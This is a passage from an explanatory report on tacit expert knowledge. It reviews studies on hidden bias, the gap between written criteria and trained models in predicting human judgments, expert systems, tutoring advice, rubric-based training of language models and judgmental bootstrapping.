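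That choice alone proves nothing, because she might value PhDs. But suppose she also prefers a man with an MBA to a woman with a PhD. Her choices now form a circle:

- She prefers the man with the MBA to the woman with the PhD.
- She is indifferent between the woman with the PhD and the man with the PhD.
- She prefers the man with the PhD to the woman with the MBA.
- She is indifferent between the woman with the MBA and the man with the MBA.

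An automatic preference for men, which she cancels whenever she can see it, fits all of this, but no consistent ranking of the four candidates does. The mug auction showed a related effect, in which an irrelevant price distribution affected people's bids much less once they had to bid under both distributions.

Because the manager never has to explain herself, the objection about insensitive interviews doesn't apply. But the test detects only influences she would reject if she knew about them, which makes it well suited to finding hidden bias but poorly suited to measuring skill. A chick sexer relies on the shape of a bump without being able to say so, and if somebody pointed it out, he would have no reason to cancel its effect. His choices would be consistent, so the test would detect no tacit knowledge, even though chick sexing is one of the most famous examples of it.

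### The articulability gap

The methods so far study one person at a time and mostly need a short list of attributes. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ask how much of a whole field's judgment of texts anyone can capture in written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgments and used them to build 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgments in ordinary settings, such as when a journal or conference accepted a paper, a magazine picked a story, or readers upvoted a joke. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

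For each task they compared three models:

- The **program model** receives only the output of computer programs, such as whether a code change makes a test fail.
- The **written-criteria model** also receives scores from a language model that reads the text and applies criteria in words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a proof.
- The **full model** is a language model trained on the texts themselves and the human verdicts, with the criterion scores attached.

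The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the written-criteria model's. To compare tasks that differ in difficulty, Spangher and colleagues also calculate the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture:

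$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{written}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

One task is to predict which stories get more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. The written criteria reach an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the articulated share is $0.165/0.292$, or 57%.

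### Have they missed some criteria?

The researchers drew on 53,413 criteria that people had already written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and ran four automatic methods for finding more. One method shows a language model examples of winners and losers and prompts it to identify what distinguishes them. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the AUC appears to level off at 0.668 as more are added. This is evidence against the objection that the researchers haven't thought of enough criteria.

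They then estimated the value of the criteria still missing with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the animals in today's traps belong to species already on the list, few common species remain. In the same way, let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the improvement in AUC from that round. The estimate is

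$$\text{value of missing criteria} \le G\,\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + s\,v_{\text{cap}} .$$

The first term is the total gain from all future rounds if each adds only $\mu$ times as much as the one before. With invented numbers, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, future rounds would add 0.001 in total. This assumes that the search finds criteria roughly in order from most to least valuable. The second term allows for $s$ exceptions, each worth at most $v_{\text{cap}}$. Spangher and colleagues tested the first term on seven past searches, using 30 early stopping points in total, and the later gains never exceeded it.

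That is reassuring about running the same automatic search for longer, but it can't account for criteria that such a search would never propose. Interviews with experts might turn up some of these, as one did when it gave Biederman and Shiffrar their rule for sexing chicks. The paper acknowledges that no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

### Is the full model using irrelevant clues?

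The full model could also be ahead because it learned patterns unrelated to quality. A joke posted at a busy time of day gets more votes, and horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and more readers. Learning these patterns would widen the gap.

Spangher and colleagues looked for features that carry information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and for features that predict success only because they are correlated with something else, such as genre. They also had a language model judge whether each suspect feature reflected the quality of the work. To test these checks, they planted false clues, including a footnote mark on 55% of successful jokes and 15% of the others, and the checks caught every planted clue. They then removed the effect of the false clues already in the data by deleting them from the texts, comparing only texts that shared the feature,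 or correcting the models' scores.

On the story task, correcting for 70 suspect features lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, with an estimated limit of 0.73. Spangher and colleagues put the share that the full model adds on this task at 34–43%. If the limit is right and the written-criteria score stays at 0.665, that share falls to about 28%. Irrelevant clues may therefore explain a good part of the original gap, although a substantial gap remains.

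Other explanations accounted for less of the gap. Perfecting the instructions to the language model that applies the criteria would add at most 0.05 to the AUC, and an ideal judge would change it by at most 0.031. Changing how the criterion scores were combined had no effect. On the story task, the part of the full model's ranking that the criteria couldn't reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap.

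### Which fields have the largest gaps

The gaps are largest in peer review and creative writing, at 34–39% of the predictable preference. On individual tasks, they reach 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding, although people often treat both as fields where a computer can check the answer. On a mathematics forum, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55), while written criteria about clarity and rigour predicted it better (about 0.65).

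The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where written criteria capture 61–85% of the preference, but calls humour "highly articulable" in the next sentence. This inconsistency arises because the figure for upvotes on r/Jokes, about 85%, is both the top of that range and the threshold for the more articulable fields. In humour, programs capture only 34% of what written criteria capture, the lowest figure of the seven fields.

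But the most predictive written criterion for jokes was "virality/shareability". Telling a judge to look for jokes that people will share is close to telling it to look for jokes they will upvote, and the knowledge needed to apply that criterion is in the language model. Spangher and colleagues accept that articulability depends on the judge. Polanyi likewise argued that a written rule is useless to someone who doesn't know how to apply it. A small gap can therefore mean that nobody had to write the tacit knowledge down because the judge already had it.

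### More judges, larger gaps

The gap between written criteria and the full model was smallest where editors or juries picked a few winners, and largest where crowds voted. In creative writing, written criteria matched the full model on best-of lists but captured only 57% of the preference in upvotes. For academic papers the share varied less, from 64% for prizes to 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (rank correlation 0.46).

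Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which rests on social life. The result fits that idea but is fairly weak support for it. The 28 tasks come from only seven fields, so they aren't independent observations, and a jury differs from a crowd in more than size. Jurors often have to justify their choices to each other, so they may favour work they can defend in words. Spangher and colleagues say that nothing in their paper explicitly tests the collective explanation.

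### Choosing by written criteria

The gap matters in practice if relying on written criteria changes which text wins. Spangher and colleagues checked how often each model's top-ranked text was the one people had chosen from several competing texts. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks, leading by 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for story upvotes. When the two models disagreed about citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

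They also had language models write new responses to existing prompts, then ranked the responses with both the full model and the written-criteria model. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the written-criteria ranking, and the written-criteria model's top-ranked response was at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. In one case, the written-criteria model ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice, full of dialogue and escalation, above a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. The full model ranked the first-person account higher.

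From this, Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses preferences that nobody has written down, while selecting by the full model loses less of what the criteria measure. The direction of this difference is plausible, but the experiment is modest. No person rated the new texts, so both models could be wrong about them. The full model also receives the criterion scores as part of its input, so some of the asymmetry is built in. Nobody trained a model to write texts that would place highly in either ranking.

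### What the gap doesn't measure

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what a trained model predicts but written criteria don't. They argue that it reflects tacit knowledge by ruling out other explanations, but don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They also tried to name what was missing from the criteria. Two people read texts with large gaps and often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, but neither these descriptions nor other attempts closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

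The gap is also calculated from a group's verdicts, whereas policy capturing studies one person's. Each voter on a story might be able to explain her own vote fully, but the total could still be hard to describe because the voters want different things. Building separate criteria for identifiable subfields didn't close the gap, but a subfield can contain many tastes. The gap also misses anything the experts know that the full model failed to learn. It could therefore overstate or understate how much of the experts' knowledge is tacit. It is more useful as a warning that a written rubric will leave out something that a model trained on cases can learn.

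### How each measure goes wrong

Policy capturing can underestimate how well an expert knows her own weights if the fitted weights are unreliable. A researcher can check by fitting the odd-numbered and even-numbered cases separately. If the two sets of weights correlate at only 0.5, even an expert with perfect self-knowledge would state weights that correlate at only about 0.7 with either set. If the two sets agree but a model with interactions predicts new judgments much better, a weighted sum is the wrong description of how she judges. The method can also overestimate her self-knowledge if she applied her stated rule while judging. In that case, her quick judgments without a scoring sheet will differ from her recorded ones.

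An expert may fail to predict her own judgments because she misunderstood the question. A test can check for this by including some changes with obvious effects, such as removing the product's name from a slogan. If she gets those wrong too, the problem is the questions.

An expert who finds the options nearly equal can make circular choices by accident. Accidental circles should run in both directions about equally often, while those caused by a hidden preference for men would always favour the men. It is harder to rule out that a manager knows about her preference and conceals it when a comparison would expose it. If the pattern disappears when her choices are anonymous, she probably knew about the preference and was hiding it.

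The articulability gap is too large if the full model relies on irrelevant clues. In that case, the model's advantage should shrink on texts from another year or publication. The gap is also too large if the criteria are poor, which a researcher could detect by checking whether an expert's own rubric beats the automatic one. A gap that is too small is easier to overlook. One sign is a criterion, like "virality", that more or less requires the judge to give the overall verdict. To find out how much the judge contributed, a researcher could have people who know nothing about the field score the texts on the same criteria. If their scores are much less predictive, the written criteria alone didn't contain the knowledge.

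## Deciding what to record from the experts

Early attempts to reproduce expert judgment in a computer relied on what experts could say. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if–then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, had several hundred of these rules. A typical rule linked the shape and staining of a bacterium to its likely identity and included a number for the strength of the evidence.

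A computer could apply such rules quickly, but getting them from a specialist was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Cho and colleagues write that it is hard for the expert to put her reasoning into words, and hard for somebody to then analyse what she said and organise it so that others can use it. The knowledge may be out of date by the time they finish.

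As Polanyi argued, even a finished rulebook needs somebody who knows how to apply it. Spangher and colleagues mention food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

### Rules from an expert and rules from cases

An engineer can collect cases with known answers and let a program find the rules, instead of asking an expert for them. Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, tried both approaches on soybean diseases. They described each diseased plant by 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. A plant pathologist gave them rules for telling 15 diseases apart, which they translated into a form a computer could apply. A program called AQ11 worked out a second set of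 rules from 290 plants whose disease they already knew.

They then tested both sets of rules on another 340 plants. AQ11's rules ranked the correct disease first for 97.6% of them and the pathologist's for 71.8%, though his still listed the correct disease among the candidates for nearly every plant. He could say which signs went with which disease, but his rules were worse at choosing between diseases with similar signs.

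The study involved one expert, one crop and one attempt to write down his rules, so a clumsy translation would count against him. It compared two sets of rules and didn't measure how often the pathologist himself would have been right. AQ11 also had help, because a program had picked its 290 plants for their variety, which an ordinary archive wouldn't offer, and the test plants came from the same collection. Somebody who knew about soybeans also had to choose the 35 attributes to record, such as the state of the stem.

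### What each kind of record offers

Diagnosed cases are only one alternative to rules. The doctor from the start of this report also left behind letters she had written to patients and her marks on her trainees' letters.

| Record | What it carries | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | What she can state, including advice on rare cases | Interviews, and the work of organising them | Weights she doesn't know she uses, and the skill of applying the rules |
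| Judged cases | The weights she actually uses | Little per case if she has already judged them, but a learner may need thousands | Her reasons, and anything she noticed that isn't in the file |
| Finished work | What she can produce | Often nothing, because it already exists | What she rejected, and quality she can recognise but not produce |
| Ratings | What she can recognise, even in work better than her own | Somebody has to make the items, and she has to judge them | How to make a good item, and her opinion of kinds nobody showed her |

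One clear advantage of rules is that they can cover cases missing from the records. An expert can say "If the patient has a fever and has just come back from a malaria region, test for malaria" in a few seconds, while a small clinic's files might contain no such patient. A learner trained only on those files would have no example to learn the rule from.

Finished work is plentiful but hard to learn from by itself. If all of the doctor's letters open with the test result, a learner can't tell whether she thinks this matters or does it out of habit. Her marks on trainees' letters can show which, but only if some trainees open theirs differently instead of copying her.

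### What expert tutors say and what they do

Cho and colleagues compared advice that experts gave in interviews with advice that a language model drew from the experts' work. They used 700 real conversations between maths tutors and children in the first to fifth grades. Each conversation stops at a child's mistake and is paired with two replies, one from the original novice tutor and one from an expert. The data therefore record the experts' finished work and allow it to be compared with a novice's.

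The experts' stated advice came from an earlier project. Researchers interviewed four expert tutors and developed a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options.

For the other advice, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o and prompted it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking questions that lead the child to notice the mistake, and ending with encouragement. In a second version, they limited it to three steps to match the experts' framework. In a third, they gave it no conversations, so it had to write the steps from its general training.

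They tested all of this advice twice. First, GPT-4o used it to reply to 122 new mistakes. Then people who had never tutored maths, in five groups of 85 to 99, used it to reply to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 on how useful and how caring it was. It also scored its own replies on how human they sounded.

| Advice | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no advice | Number of novices | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
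|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 | 0.84 |
| Experts' three-step framework | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps written without conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps from conversations | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Eight steps from conversations (the number varied between runs) | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The longer list from the conversations gave the best results in both tests. GPT-4o scored 0.25 points higher with it than with the experts' framework, and the novices scored 0.52 points higher. Novices using the list scored about the same as the experts, though the true difference could be anywhere from 0.6 points worse to 0.8 points better.

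About four-fifths of the novices' advantage over those with the experts' framework came from their scores on caring. Their replies scored 0.82 points closer to the experts' on caring, and the difference in usefulness wasn't significant. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Good try". The framework mentions encouragement only as one option in a long list.

This makes the result weaker evidence of tacit knowledge. An expert tutor could surely tell a novice to praise the child's effort first. The interviews produced a scheme for classifying decisions, not the advice the same experts might have written for a beginner. So the study shows that the experts' replies contained something useful that one interview project didn't emphasise, but not that the experts were unable to say it.

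It is also unclear how much the conversations contributed. Cho and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-4o's replies with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The steps from conversations still beat the experts' framework, but they weren't significantly better than the steps written without any conversations. These models may already have learned what the experts' replies could add. General tips from two university teaching websites also did about as well overall as the eight steps, although the eight steps produced more useful replies. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations, it extracted steps that also beat the general tips overall.

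### Can the scores be trusted?

In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the steps, followed them and marked the results. The pattern was similar when Grok 4 Fast did the marking. Cho and colleagues also had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies, with six raters per reply. Their average overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a rank correlation of 0.71). Agreement was stronger on caring (0.79) than on usefulness (0.54).

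This supports using the scores to tell a good reply from a poor one. But forty replies are too few to confirm a quarter-point difference between two kinds of advice. Agreement was also weaker on usefulness, which matters more to a child who can't do the sum.

Another reason for doubt is that the experts' own scores were only about 0.04 points above those of GPT-4o with no advice. Either GPT-4o was already as good at this task as expert tutors, or the scores miss much of what makes the experts good. Nobody measured whether the children went on to solve similar problems, though that would help decide between these explanations.

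### Written rubrics or recorded preferences

People who train language models face a similar choice about how to score each answer a model gives. They can write a rubric and have another language model apply it, or collect human judgments and train a model to predict them, as developers have done with ratings of summaries.

A rubric resembles the rules of an expert system, but its criteria can be less precise because a language model interprets them. One of Spangher and colleagues' criteria for a proof is "brief, inevitable, clear argument". MYCIN could not have applied that, but a language model has read many proofs and can make a reasonable attempt. Rubrics are also easy to change, and anyone can read one to see what it rewards. Human judgments take longer to collect as tasks become longer, because somebody has to read the whole answer each time.

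Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for written criteria in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. They generated a checklist for each instruction, scored a model's answers item by item, and trained the model on the scores. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. But several of those benchmarks test whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which are easy to turn into a checklist.

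The evidence for training on preferences comes from Spangher and colleagues, whose models trained on texts and verdicts usually predicted human choices better than written criteria did. They recommend rubrics where this difference in accuracy, the articulability gap, is small, and more caution where it is large. But the size of the gap is an imperfect guide. On a mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for predicting which answer the questioner accepted than for predicting votes, yet relying on written criteria reduced correct picks by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only about 1 for votes. A small loss of accuracy matters more when the best candidates are close together.

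A learner can use both a rubric and the experts' judgments, as Spangher and colleagues' full model did. The rubric can cover requirements that people can state, including ones too rare to show up in the judgments, and the judgments can cover the rest.

How people give their judgments also matters. Spangher and colleagues collected choices people had already made for their own purposes. They argue that people who know they are being studied tend to fall back on preferences they can put into words. If they are right, asking experts to justify every score may record much the same knowledge as a rubric, at greater expense.

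### Can a system trained on text hold tacit knowledge?

According to Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, somebody must first extract tacit knowledge and put it into words before AI can learn or use it. The evidence is a review of 102 randomised trials of policies that help people into work, with 668 estimated effects. For vocational training, programme design and setting explained about 30% of the variation in results. Brookings suggests that the rest may partly reflect the know-how of the people who ran the programmes.

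Unexplained variation may reflect know-how, but it also includes chance and every unmeasured variable, so we can't use it to measure how much know-how matters. The piece also quotes ChatGPT saying that it can't acquire tacit knowledge through practice as a person would, but a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence. The main claim confuses an answer with the knowledge behind it, since a learner can use a doctor's diagnoses even if the doctor never explains them.

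Collins and Thorne (2026) make a better argument about access in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking to each other in small groups, and language models aren't present for those conversations.

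Some of this knowledge leaves written traces. One physicist complained that the journal's authors mostly cited each other, which anyone can check. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in this way, but they worry that statistics would also rule out radical new ideas. A learner could also study thousands of physicists' decisions about what to read and what to ignore, and so learn from the results of their conversations without hearing them.

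Collins and Thorne go further and say that language models won't exceed human understanding because they lack original thought. This claim is harder to defend. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that somebody found with the AI model Fable and announced in July 2026. A short calculation can verify it. But the example doesn't refute the argument about access, because a field with such clear tests is unlike one where experts must decide which odd paper deserves their time.

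In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) asks whether a language model can hold tacit knowledge. She uses a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, who thought that neural networks couldn't meet it. A system with explicit knowledge of a rule stores the rule as a statement and looks it up. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule describes, perhaps for some other reason. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs may conform to a rule about ears and also to one about pupils. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when it stores no statement of the rule, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

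Budding's evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internals. In one, researchers found where a model represented the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed it to Berlin. In the model's answers, a person walking to the tower would then pass the Brandenburg Gate. The single change affected answers to several related questions, as we would expect if they all depended on one internal structure. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and some philosophers object to calling such a structure "knowledge".

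Her argument is a good answer to the claim that a neural network can only hold knowledge as sentences, but it doesn't show that a model has acquired human experts' unstated knowledge. The knowledge in this experiment is tacit only in the model, since people can say where the Eiffel Tower is. The articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured is better evidence that a model has acquired what experts leave unstated, though it isn't proof.

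### Cues that never reach the record

These arguments often confuse two limits. An expert may be unable to explain how she judges, but a learner that sees enough of her answers may still learn to judge as she does. She may also be responding to something that nobody recorded, in which case more answers won't help.

Collins and Thorne give a good example of an unrecorded cue. In the early days of a type of carbon dioxide laser, many scientists built one from circuit diagrams and found that it didn't work. They had put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it. People who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, which turned out to be essential. Some of the people who copied the habit succeeded without knowing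 why. The diagram showed that a lead connected the two parts but didn't show its length, which a photograph might have.

A small calculation shows what happens to a learner in this position. Suppose a doctor scores how urgently a patient needs treatment, using a blood result $b$ and the patient's breathing $u$. Each is $+1$ if it is worrying and $-1$ if it isn't, and both values are equally common. Her score is

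$$a = 3b + 4u ,$$

but the file contains only $b$. If breathing is unrelated to the blood result, the learner can do no better than predict $3b$, and its mean squared error is 16. A million more files would leave that error unchanged.

Sick patients tend to have both signs. Suppose the two agree in 75% of patients. The average value of $u$ is then $0.5b$ for a given blood result, so the best prediction is $3b + 4(0.5b) = 5b$, with an error of 12. The learner has recovered part of the missing information by giving the blood result more weight than the doctor does. If a hospital then uses the learner on patients whose breathing is unrelated to their blood results, the error rises to 20, which is worse than if it had never learned the connection.

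The record can also contain a clue that the expert would never use. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses well because every horse picture in its collection carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test didn't reveal that the classifier relied on the watermark.

To look for missing cues, the doctor can score a group of patients again some time after seeing them, using only their files with the names removed. If her new scores differ from her bedside scores about as much as the learner's predictions do, the files probably lack something she used. If her new scores are much closer to her bedside scores than the predictions are, the information is in the files and the learner has failed to use it.

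### Building the record

Suppose a hospital wants to record how its best doctors judge urgency. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Store everything the doctor saw.** Keep the scan itself as well as the report on it, and a recording of the patient's breathing if possible. Watch her work for a day and note what she looks at, because she may not think to mention it.
2. **Vary the attributes independently.** For each pair of important attributes, count how many cases have both, only one, or neither. If worrying blood results almost always come with laboured breathing, look for patients who have one without the other.
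3. **Keep the doctor within her expertise.** Searching for unusual combinations will turn up cases unlike any she has met, and her answers to those would be guesses. Let her decline a case or mark her answer as a guess, and send such cases to somebody who has seen more of them.
4. **Take her answer before asking for reasons.** A scoring sheet that she fills in first may replace her judgment with her stated rule. Ask for her rules in a separate session, especially for dangerous conditions that the files rarely contain.
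5. **Repeat some cases without telling her.** Wait a few weeks and mix them in with new ones. Half the mean squared difference between her two answers estimates the noise in a single answer, and fifty repeated cases give that estimate a standard error of about 20%. If her two answers to a case typically differ by 2 points, the noise in each answer is about 1.4 points, so a learner that typically misses her answers by 1.4 points has little left to learn from her.

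## When a learner gives better answers than the experts it was trained on

A learner can be more accurate than the expert it was trained on if it copies her judgment without her inconsistency. Suppose a doctor scores how urgently patients need treatment. She gives a patient 6 on Monday morning but would have given the same patient 8 on Friday night. That difference has nothing to do with the patient, so it makes her less accurate on average. A learner fitted to hundreds of her scores has no information about which days she was tired, so it predicts the score she would usually give. If her usual scores have a mean squared error of 4 and her day-to-day noise adds 2, her error is 6 and the learner's is 4.

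This learner is a model of the expert, trained to predict her judgments without any data on whether they were right. The simplest version is the weighted sum that researchers use in policy capturing, but here it replaces the expert instead of describing her. Psychologists call this "judgmental bootstrapping" because it improves her judgments using only those judgments.

### Clinicians against models of themselves

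*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the model's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses.

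| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Simple formula based on known diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best weighted sum for these patients | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 pairs. The result mostly held for new patients too. When Goldberg built each model from about 86 patients and tested it on the rest, the model was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the correlation rose by only 0.03 on average, and even the best clinician was far from perfect.

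The task should have favoured the clinicians. Many believed that the pattern across the scales mattered more than the individual scores, and a weighted sum can't represent such patterns. In an earlier experiment that Goldberg describes, Yntema and Torgerson taught people a rule about size, shape and colour that wasn't a weighted sum. One person's answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.84, but a weighted sum fitted to those answers reached 0.89.

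Dawes (1971), in *A case study of graduate admissions*, studied a committee that chose graduate students. The committee predicted success less accurately than two of the conventional measures did on their own. A weighted sum fitted to the committee's judgments also predicted success better than the committee did. Success meant ratings by the faculty, according to his later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. But the faculty could only rate students who had been admitted, so the ratings couldn't show whether the committee was good at spotting applicants who would have failed. This probably lowers the committee's measured accuracy more than the model's, because the committee's judgments had decided who got in.

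Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that a model of the expert will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and thought people could therefore use one even without outcomes to check it against. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed later work and found that the models' predictions were often similar to the experts', though three studies showed that the models improved companies' production decisions. The usual benefits therefore seem to be slightly better accuracy and not having to ask the expert about every case.

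### When the expert beats the model

A weighted sum leaves out the expert's noise, but it also leaves out anything useful she does that a weighted sum can't represent. The lens model equation shows which matters more:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

All five terms are correlations:

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the true outcomes.
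- $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the attributes predicts the outcomes.
- $R_s$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts her judgments. Noise lowers it, and so does any use of attributes in combination.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if her weights are good.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in her judgments. It is high if she responds correctly to something the sums miss.

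The equation comes from splitting the outcome into the part that a weighted sum predicts and a remainder, and splitting her judgments in the same way. Because the sums are fitted by regression, neither remainder is correlated with either predicted part. Her accuracy is therefore the agreement between the two predicted parts plus the agreement between the two remainders, each scaled by the size of the parts involved.

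The model of the expert keeps the predicted part of her judgments and drops the remainder. Its accuracy is $G R_e$. Her consistency, $R_s$, disappears from the formula because shrinking or stretching a set of predictions doesn't change their correlation with anything. The model beats her when

$$G R_e (1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Suppose $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $G = 0.9$. The model's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the expert's is $0.504 + 0.428C$. The expert scores about 0.55 when $C$ is 0.1, well below the model, and about 0.76 when $C$ is 0.6, slightly above it. They tie when $C$ is about 0.50, so the expert is worth keeping only if a good deal of what the weighted sum leaves out of her judgment is valid.

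Goldberg's clinicians had an average $C$ of 0.08. With their other averages ($G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$ and $R_s = 0.77$), they would have needed about 0.13 to tie with their models. But in one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician's judgments had a correlation of 0.20 with the outcomes, and the typical model's only 0.13. The clinicians' weights were poor for these patients ($G = 0.24$), so the models that copied them predicted poorly too. A $C$ of 0.06 would have been enough for a tie, and the clinicians had 0.19. Using such models blindly is therefore risky. A hospital that has no outcomes can't calculate $G$ or $C$, so it can't tell whether its patients are like that group.

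### A better copy can be a worse judge

Modern learners can model more than weighted sums. A neural network trained on enough of the expert's judgments can learn that she finds two mild symptoms alarming when they occur together, and so capture part of what $C$ measures, though this doesn't always help.

For the expert above, with $R_s = 0.7$, the weighted sum explains 49% of the variance in her judgments. If another 25% comes from consistent habits that the sum can't represent, and the remaining 26% is noise, a learner that copies everything but the noise has an accuracy of $r_a/\sqrt{0.74}$.

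| | $C = 0.1$ | $C = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Weighted sum fitted to her judgments | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Learner that copies everything except the noise | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The better copy beats the expert in both cases, because it removes only the noise in her judgments. But when her habits are mostly superstition, the weighted sum does better still, because it is too simple to copy them. The better copy would predict her judgments more accurately in both cases, so the learners' answers have to be checked against outcomes to find out whether her habits are worth copying.

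Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so their valid extra knowledge had to come from how they combined those scores. At a bedside, a doctor can also use cues that nobody records. These can raise her $C$, but a learner that sees only the record can't capture them by copying her more closely.

### Does the model need her tacit weights?

If a model of an expert beats her, that does not prove it has extracted her tacit knowledge and applied it more reliably, because the model might do nearly as well with other weights. Dawes (1972) claimed in the subtitle of *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even "random linear models" are superior to real judges.

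Suppose the correct weights on four unrelated attributes are 3, 2, 2 and 1. A model that weights all four equally makes predictions that have a 0.94 correlation with the correct answers. So someone who knows only that all four attributes help, and adds them up without mistakes, can beat an expert who has the right weights but applies them inconsistently.

An expert can often say which attributes help and which hurt. To find out whether the fitted weights contain anything more, a researcher could compare the model with an equal-weights sum that uses only the directions the expert states. If the two do equally well, the gain came from consistency and was available without studying the expert's judgments. Camerer compared models of experts with equal-weights models, but didn't establish general conditions under which one beats the other.

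### Outvoting the individual

Combining several experts can remove more noise than modelling one. In Goldberg's study, averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. Fitting a model to the averaged ratings then lowered it slightly, since averaging had already removed most of the noise. The most accurate clinician, at 0.39, did better than the averaged ratings, but nobody could have identified that clinician without outcomes. Goldberg found that a clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy, and that agreement with the group wasn't a reliable guide either.

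A learner trained on many people's answers can do something similar, even if nobody asked all of those people about the same case. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language models on written records of games from Lichess, a free chess website, to predict what came next. They trained each model only on games between players rated below a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models had no board or list of rules, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

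The models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but only when Zhang and colleagues changed how the models chose moves. Each model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how it uses those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

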